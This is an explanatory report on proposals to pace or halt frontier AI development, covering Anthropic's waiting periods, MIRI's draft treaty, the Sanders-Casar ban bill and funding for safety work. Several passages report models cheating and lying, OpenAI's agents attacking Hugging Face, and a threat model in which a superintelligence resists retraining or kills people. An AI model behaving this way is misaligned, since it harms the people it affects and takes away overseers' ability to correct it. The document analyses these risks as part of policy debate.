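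The company has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Parekh adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving from capabilities to safety and security work, and that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

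Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the training delay slows Anthropic down. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pre-training and would have spent the next six weeks on post-training anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Embedded evaluators could give a better answer if Anthropic let them publish it.

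### How much time the waits would buy

Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, Anthropic will lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations of Claude. If all progress stopped during each wait, the total delay would be

6 × 14 = 84 days.

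Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, close to the year or two that Amodei wants.

But progress would not stop, because the company could continue its research with the previous model. If the new model makes research *r* times as fast, then

time lost per generation = length of wait × (1 − 1/*r*).

If each model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the one before, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 4.7 days per generation, or 28 days over six generations. A 60-day wait delays it by 20 days per generation, or 120 days in total.

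More detailed modelling gives results of a similar size. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, while Lifland estimates the effect on two earlier milestones:

| Length of wait | Häggström's method, six generations | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
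|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 37 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 360 to 540 days | 126 days, for a 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The two sets of estimates are not independent, because both rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland also stresses that his estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges. Still, the basic reason for the small effect, that the previous model is usually only slightly worse, is convincing. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide an extra year or two. The fifth principle could add more time, but nobody can say how much until a law defines the thresholds.

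In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay is mainly meant to improve security and alignment before training begins, so the estimate is a poor measure of its value.

Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He thinks anyone who might be about to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when the only safe choice is to stop.

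RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, defends Anthropic by arguing that if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only 60% when somebody else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. If those numbers are roughly right, this is a reasonable argument against stopping, but a weaker one against waiting longer than 14 days. On Gould and Bostock's figures, a 60-day wait would delay Anthropic by about 89 days more than a 14-day one. Anthropic could lose its lead as a result, because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, but it would still be near the frontier.

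### How other developers responded

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right" after the September essay. Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down, according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Parekh reports that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented.

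OpenAI has since done the most of the three. On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". But The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that they named no outside body to verify such steps. In October Altman had talked to staff about three industry proposals for pacing, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that developers would find it hard to agree on one.

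Part of the difficulty is choosing a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using how well a pre-trained model predicts text. For each word fragment, the model gives a probability to every possible continuation. If *p* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then

loss = average of −ln *p*,

perplexity = *e* raised to the power of the loss.

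A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, equivalent to choosing between two equally likely options. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's private code. Models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would not pass an agreed limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone.

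Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's loss curve but noted that each company tests its models on different code, so the scores are not comparable. He also warned that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. He gave the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A limit based on loss would treat the two models as equals because their losses are almost the same, at about 0.904.

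Google and xAI both signed the White House Accord, but neither appears to have announced its own waiting period or training delay. Hassabis had already proposed a different approach in July. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wanted a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would oversee. Its reviews before release would be voluntary at first, but might later become a condition for selling a model.

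### Why companies may need permission

Anthropic can adopt a waiting period by itself, but agreeing on one with OpenAI is legally riskier, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back products. If both companies promised not to release a more capable model before June, even for safety reasons, customers would have less choice and neither company would have to worry about the other's next launch, much as in a cartel. A court might accept the agreement, but the risk of an investigation could discourage companies from making it. Amodei therefore says that some useful coordination needs government support, and Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what the law allows.

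Governments could also check that everyone complies. Fortune (2026) reported in July that staff at leading AI companies had written a letter asking the US government for help. Experts told the magazine that no company could credibly slow down alone, and that the companies wanted neutral rules that applied to all of them.

That help may be slow to arrive. Parekh says Washington called Amodei's September plan a hoax, and President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which improves the chances of a bill. But Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coldly.

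### What coordination with China would require

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A long American slowdown would therefore use up the lead unless China slowed down too. He wants the US to seek China's cooperation on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and he supports three bills to tighten restrictions. The White House has already agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

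Unlike a hotline, which only requires each side to pass on information, a pacing agreement would require each side to check what the other was doing. A waiting period would be especially hard to verify, because it restricts which models a company's researchers can use internally. Inspectors would probably need a register of hashes and access to internal records. A limit on computing power might be easier to check, since large data centres are hard to hide.

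Export controls could make such a deal easier or harder to reach. They help preserve the American lead, which gives the United States more room to slow down, but China may be reluctant to accept inspections from a country that is trying to hold it back.

Lifland thinks Amodei relies too little on international coordination. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that the US was serious, then try to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would have the US resume as slowly as it could without losing.

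### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but objects that his company is winning the race he wants to slow. He argues that all the September proposals benefit Anthropic, which could revise them whenever they became inconvenient, and that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because if they earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

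The November essay partly answers this by calling for compulsory testing and for government power to block Anthropic's models, which goes well beyond self-regulation. But Karpf's point about advantage still has force. A limit that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve the current order, with Anthropic near the top, and Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice developers' commercial advantage. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest public offering on record. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay, so investors apparently did not expect the new measures to cost much.

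### The cost of slowing down

Others object that slowing down would postpone the benefits of AI or give rivals the lead. Amodei himself believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, even a four-month delay would mean that many people die of diseases AI could have cured.

He replies that progress will still seem fast. Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) goes further with the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Pacing could speed up progress overall if it prevented a disaster that would otherwise have led governments to shut down much of the industry. If no such disaster was coming, patients would wait longer for the same cures.

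How much of its lead the US would lose depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If Chinese developers kept their current pace, a delay of 126 days would use up about 70% of a 6-month lead, or about a third of a 12-month lead. RogerDearnaley thinks the danger has fallen because American companies have made it harder for Chinese developers to train on their models' outputs. But if Chinese developers still learn much from American models, slower progress in the US would slow them down too.

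## Proposals to halt superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, wants governments to stop frontier developers from building superintelligence, for decades if necessary, rather than only slow them down. Other campaigners and some lawmakers also want a ban, though they differ on how long it should last and what it should cover.

### MIRI's argument

In the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) gives a shorter version of the argument, also aimed at readers who think extinction is much less likely.

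Advocates of a halt argue that developers cannot write a goal into a model's weights by hand or reliably read one from them, so a model may behave well in training and pursue something else later. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still jailbreak frontier models, and that models cheat and lie despite their developers' best efforts. If developers cannot fix these faults, the argument goes, they are unlikely to control a system much smarter than they are.

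Developers may be unable to recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligence. They can retrain a chatbot that misbehaves, but a superintelligence with the wrong goals could stop them from retraining it. It might kill people to prevent them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Some alignment problems may appear only in systems that capable, so success with weaker models would not show that the same methods work on a superintelligence.

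Nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so Scher and colleagues want to halt development well before AI becomes dangerous. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since nuclear regulators take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task.

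Evidence from current models supports the first step, although the low cheating rates of Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that training can improve behaviour. The claim that failure would be final is much harder to test, because testing it directly would require building the system. The 10% argument depends on a halt being effective and having tolerable downsides, but not on the book's near-certainty.

### From research to advocacy

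MIRI spent years trying to solve alignment itself. From 2013, it concentrated on Agent Foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal reasoner would think and act, and from 2017 to 2020 on engineering-heavy alignment research. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its top priority because, according to *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about policy. MIRI's lack of success is limited evidence about other alignment researchers' chances, since most of them use different methods.

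OpenAI hopes that AI systems will do much of this research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones may be misaligned. They accept that the plan might work if companies became far more cautious, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

### Limits on training and research

MIRI's draft agreement limits the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform, used in training. It measures groups of chips against the H100, an Nvidia chip.

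| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Medium-sized training | From 10²² FLOP up to those limits | Needs advance approval and may use only listed techniques |
| Small-scale training | Below 10²² FLOP | Needs no approval |
| Owning a group of chips | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

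DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was near the state of the art in August 2025, with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit. By then, developers had made between 50 and 100 models that exceeded the limit. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale without an exemption.

The limit on chips fits the limits on training. At an optimistic but realistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ useful operations a second, so

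time to reach 10²² FLOP = 10²² / (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take 100 times as long, about two years. Ten such groups working together would need about ten weeks, so the draft counts chips networked for a shared task as one group.

Limits on computing would soon weaken if researchers kept finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. The amount needed for a given level of capability has been falling about threefold a year. A single discovery can also reduce it suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2.

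The draft therefore prohibits research that would make general AI more capable or make the agreement harder to verify. It allows exemptions for narrower uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make a halt last.

### Whether anyone could verify a halt

Each country would have to register every group of chips above the limit and bring it into a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Private owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would have to provide its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors on site would each have to approve the run.

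Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 H100 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search could become quite difficult below 100, although the proposed legal limit is 16. Sales records and whistleblowers would help with the search. Inspectors would also have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Tamper-resistant features in the chips might eventually allow remote checks, but good versions could take two to five years to develop, so inspectors would need physical access at first.

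A country could therefore probably hide a few dozen chips. That matters little while so few chips cannot produce a dangerous model. But if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, governments would have to watch ever smaller groups:

chips that need monitoring after *n* years = 16 / 3*ⁿ*.

The limit would be about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Monitoring chips therefore depends on the ban on research, which is harder to check because developing a new algorithm doesn't require a large building. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and note that perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

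That small number is less reassuring than it was in November 2025. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research, so a secret project might need fewer skilled people. Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of AI research, governments would also have to control how people ran existing models. Their draft focuses on training, so it would probably have to be more intrusive to work as well today.

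### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, a much shorter proposal that has attracted wide public support. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

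More than 71,000 people have signed a statement calling for superintelligence not to be built for now. They include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In the organisers' own polling, 64% agreed and only 5% supported the status quo, as thezvi reported in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

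The statement does not specify who would decide whether its conditions had been met. A few prominent doubters might block a consensus indefinitely, or a government in a hurry might appoint a panel certain to declare a consensus. MIRI's suggested conditions are more specific and include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement on methods that would work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

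### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI in the US. Their announcement referred to the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Lawmakers in the UK have also proposed a ban, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

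Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either any AI that outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or any AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Developers would immediately have to pause work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place, after which developers would need a federal charter. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, call "the corporate death penalty".

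The bill goes further by banning systems with any "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five of the six listed traits. They are the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
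- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

One trait is enough to make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system, even internally.

The bill has not become law. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Its chances may improve once Democrats take over Congress, though President Trump could still veto it.

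### Existing models and the narrower ban

Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the bill would outlaw models already in use. The bill's sponsors said in their own press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". CAIS's honesty tests suggest that many models can also deceive humans.

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems. In their summary, the sponsors also expect the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so companies might be able to keep modified versions of their models. However, researchers still struggle to remove such capabilities without damaging useful ones. The critics are right about the bill's wording, which reaches today's frontier models and so goes much further than a ban on superintelligence. Supporters who think those models are already too dangerous may welcome that.

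In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement until people have better control of the process. He hopes some Republicans would support it. The ban would target the quickest likely route to superintelligence and leave most uses of AI alone. But its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, a term the September bill uses once without defining, and set a limit on the use of AI in AI research.

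### Whether other countries would join

In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026) supports an AI agency and perhaps a temporary pause, but argues that a permanent ban by the US alone would leave the country behind. MIRI's analysis partly supports his argument. Scher and colleagues estimated that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

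The bill would require the US government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. Some people in the industry object to pausing before other countries agree. Hassabis has said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Casar replies that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk.

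Trump's position is a bigger obstacle. In September he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They believe it would exist if leaders understood the danger, and they suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust and transparency.

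Member countries would encourage reluctant countries to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and chip-making equipment. If any country still worked towards superintelligence, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project in ways similar to the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose as a deterrent.

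Arms control provides some precedent for MIRI's proposed agreement. International inspectors monitor more than 700 nuclear facilities, and the US and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons. A nonproliferation treaty can be useful even if a few countries evade it, whereas MIRI's agreement would have to stop every attempt to build superintelligence.

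### The cost of waiting

A halt would give up whatever benefits better general models could bring, including in medicine. MIRI's draft reduces this loss by keeping existing models and exempting some specialised ones. Marcus prefers a conditional rule suggested by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more powerful systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control those systems. He argues that this rule would give companies a reason to meet the standard, whereas ending a permanent ban would require Congress to pass a new law.

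The value of a halt depends largely on what researchers could achieve during it. If a 20-year halt cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%, many people would accept 20 years of slower medical progress in return. Far fewer would if the risk fell only to 9% because researchers lacked more advanced systems to study. Amodei rejects a halt, but his view that today's models are capable enough for useful alignment research strengthens the case for stopping now. Scher and colleagues think that even a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

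### Who would hold the power

MIRI's agreement would give the US and China great power. They would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, and each could veto decisions. In an emergency, the head of the agreement's technical body could immediately change the training limits for up to 30 days. Governments would also track chips and question researchers, and Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers.

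Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative to new government powers is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. This argument mainly addresses readers who are more optimistic than MIRI, which doubts that anyone could control a superintelligence soon. Those readers have to weigh government powers that would begin at once against a private concentration of power that might never happen. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting the government powers to narrow purposes, sharing control between countries and making decisions transparent.

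Few individuals would be monitored directly at first, because 16 H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. But if algorithms kept improving, governments might eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, which is one reason they propose restricting research instead.

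## How safety priorities are weighed against commercial development

A legal halt to AI development would apply regardless of market demand. Most other safety strategies have to compete with commercial development for researchers, money and computing power, and customers pay mainly for capability. The organisations that put safety first give several reasons for doing so, some much better supported than others.

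### How large the gap is

Nobody publishes a full account of global spending on AI safety, but several partial counts exist. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimates how many people at the leading developers work on safety. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (Manifund, 2026) lists the main donors and their giving. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) classifies papers from 12 conferences.

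| Measure | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff at four developers, March 2026 | About 373, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees | Olson's rough estimate of full-time safety roles |
| People working on AI safety worldwide, 2025 | About 1,100, including 600 in technical research | An estimate from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work |
| Donations | About $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | The sum of 13 funders in Manifund's list |
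| Safety's share of AI papers, 2020–2025 | 2.8% | Keyword searches of 102,329 papers, with a language model checking the matches |

All of these figures could be very inaccurate. The worldwide staff estimate is probably too low, since earlier versions missed people who were already in the field. The donation total counts some money twice, because some funders give through others. Its largest entry, $1 billion from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is for catastrophic risks in general. The share of papers leaves out work that researchers publish only online, which is common in AI safety.

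Government funding is harder to add up. In the UK, for example, ARIA has a £59 million programme, and the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million, some of it from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

Developers spend far more than the listed donors give. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). At that rate, it spent as much every eleven or twelve days as all those donors together gave in 2025.

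But that bill also covers serving customers and Anthropic's own safety work. If 5% of it went to safety, that would be about $450 million in six months, more than the donors gave in an average six months of 2025. How much developers spend on safety internally is therefore the most important missing number. Developers' job advertisements suggest selling is a growing priority. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related jobs rose over a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's.

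### Safety as a public good

A public good is something that benefits people whether or not they pay for it. A developer that stops someone from using its model to start a pandemic protects its rivals' customers as much as its own. If a safeguard costs *c* and prevents expected harm *H*, and the developer would bear a share *k* of that harm, the safeguard pays for itself only if

*k* × *H* > *c*.

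Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm, of which the developer would bear 5% through lawsuits and lost sales. The developer would save only $50 million, so it has a financial reason to skip the safeguard, even though society would gain a net $900 million.

CAIS, LawZero, ARIA and the donors behind outside evaluators all rely on some version of this argument. It is convincing for rare disasters and for research that rivals can copy, but much weaker for everyday reliability, because customers soon notice when an agent deletes their files. The argument is also part of the reasoning behind CAIS's rule against raising capabilities.

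The argument would fail if developers paid for enough protection against rare disasters without laws or donations. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons are a partial counterexample, but the company no longer commits to security strong enough to stop states from stealing its model weights. OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, which suggests that companies pay more readily once they have seen what a failure can cost them. Liability laws could have a similar effect before a disaster by raising *k*.

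### Whether safe products sell

Anthropic's "race to the top" strategy assumes that safety helps a company compete. The best evidence for this comes from recruitment. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's commitment to safety appeared to have attracted top engineers, and Jan Leike joined the company after criticising OpenAI's priorities.

The evidence from sales is weaker. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That shows a safety-minded company can sell a great deal, but its customers may just have wanted a capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic struggled that quarter compared with OpenAI and others, largely because of the practical quality of its models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same quarter,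 so OpenAI should have lost ground if many customers chose a developer by its safety record. One quarter proves little, though, especially as OpenAI reported that the attack had no effect on its customers' data.

Customers will probably pay for safeguards that protect them, such as resistance to instructions hidden in e-mails. They have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, and may resent filters that block legitimate requests. A good test would compare sales of two models with similar abilities and prices. If the model with stronger protection against catastrophic misuse sold no better, the commercial argument for safety would fail for the risks that most concern safety researchers.

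Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's share filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A company that expected investors to reward such sacrifices would have little reason to play them down. Amodei was more open on the day the shares began trading, when he said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026).

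### Whether useful research needs frontier access

Anthropic also argues that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind do much of their safety research on their own models. The Hugging Face attack supports Anthropic's argument, because most of the agents ran on an internal model that outsiders could not have studied beforehand.

But researchers can study a frontier model without building one, as METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic show, and CAIS has done useful experiments on downloadable models. The case for building frontier models is strongest for research that changes how they are trained, which outside evaluators normally cannot do. That case would be much weaker if results from downloadable models regularly held for frontier ones, or if developers gave outsiders enough access to run such experiments. Developers currently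 control that access and can remove findings from the published results, as Anthropic did with METR's.

### Whether a careful developer displaces a careless one

Anthropic's "calculated bet" requires more than being careful. Some of its work has to replace work that less careful companies would otherwise have done. Let *q* be the risk from a unit of the careful company's work, where the same amount of a careless rival's work has a risk of 1. If a share *d* of the careful company's work displaces the rival's, then

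change in risk per unit of work = *q* − *d*.

If careful development is half as risky as careless development, *q* is 0.5, and the company reduces total risk only if each unit of its work displaces more than half a unit of careless work. If it displaces only 0.3, total risk rises by 0.2 for each unit of the company's work, even though the company is safer than its rivals.

Nobody has measured *d*. It is probably fairly high for researchers, since someone who joins Anthropic cannot also work for OpenAI. It may also be high for chips in the short run, while supply is limited, but it is likely to be lower over several years. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing, and orders on that scale encourage suppliers to build more.

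*q* is somewhat uncertain too. In Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without it. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down alone. That was slightly too pessimistic, since Anthropic announced a short waiting period and training delay in November.

The displacement argument would be much more convincing if rivals cut their investment or adopted costly safeguards as Anthropic grew. Rivals did copy its safety framework, but there is little sign that they invested less.

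### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The law professor Stavros Gadinis, quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing Elon Musk's very high offer, even if they had thought him the wrong owner. A public benefit charter is meant to avoid that situation. But experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how it measures its benefit to society.

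The company's share structure is more unusual. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before going public, describes five classes of shares:

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None on general matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
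| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |

The trust is a group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic who are supposed to keep it to its public purpose. It elects four of the seven directors, and the general vote elects the other three (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trustees choose their own successors. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither can vote on general matters. The founders can give away their wealth without losing control, which ends only if the number of founders in their holding company stays below three for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

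This gives Anthropic strong protection against outside shareholders who want faster growth, but much less against the founders. Mowshowitz writes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and he sees the trust as a body for good governance more than for AI safety. Before the filing, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the agreement governing the trust was not public.

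A voting structure also cannot remove the pressure to pay bills. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its public offering and a private sale (Anthropic, 2026), but $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If the board wanted to pause for a year, the company would still have to pay for the data centres. Zinner notes that suppliers also have contractual rights over some of Anthropic's financing, though there is no evidence that they have used these rights to influence the company.

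### The OpenAI Foundation and Safe Superintelligence

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. Formally, the Foundation has more control than Anthropic's trust because its power covers the whole board. But at the time, almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so they were largely overseeing themselves.

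The Foundation is also becoming a major donor. Manifund expects it to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, after giving nothing in 2025. In June the Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes defences against biological and cyber threats. By 1 November it had not published a list of these grants. Its wealth depends heavily on OpenAI's value, so a decision to slow the company down could shrink the Foundation's grant budget.

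Ilya Sutskever, who had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence, so that they would not have to rush to satisfy customers or launch products. By April 2025 investors had valued the company at $32 billion.

The plan removes the pressure to please customers, but investors will eventually expect a return, which would have to come from the most dangerous AI product. The company also gives up the chance to learn from releasing weaker models first, as OpenAI hopes to do. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that there was value in letting people see powerful AI in use, and that the plan might change.

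### The pressures on nonprofits

Nonprofits have to please donors rather than sell AI, and there are few large donors. Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72% of the 2025 donations in Manifund's list. Most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. An organisation with several funders can therefore still depend on one person.

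Donors can also influence what grantees say in public. In October 2026 the same fund withdrew a recommended grant to a researcher because of his public statements. It has said it does not want to support work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. A funder is entitled to set such standards, but grantees who want to criticise a company harshly may be unsure what criticism the funder would accept.

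Some donors have also invested in the companies. Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original funder, led Anthropic's first investment round in 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic also took part. All of them, or their foundations, now fund AI safety.

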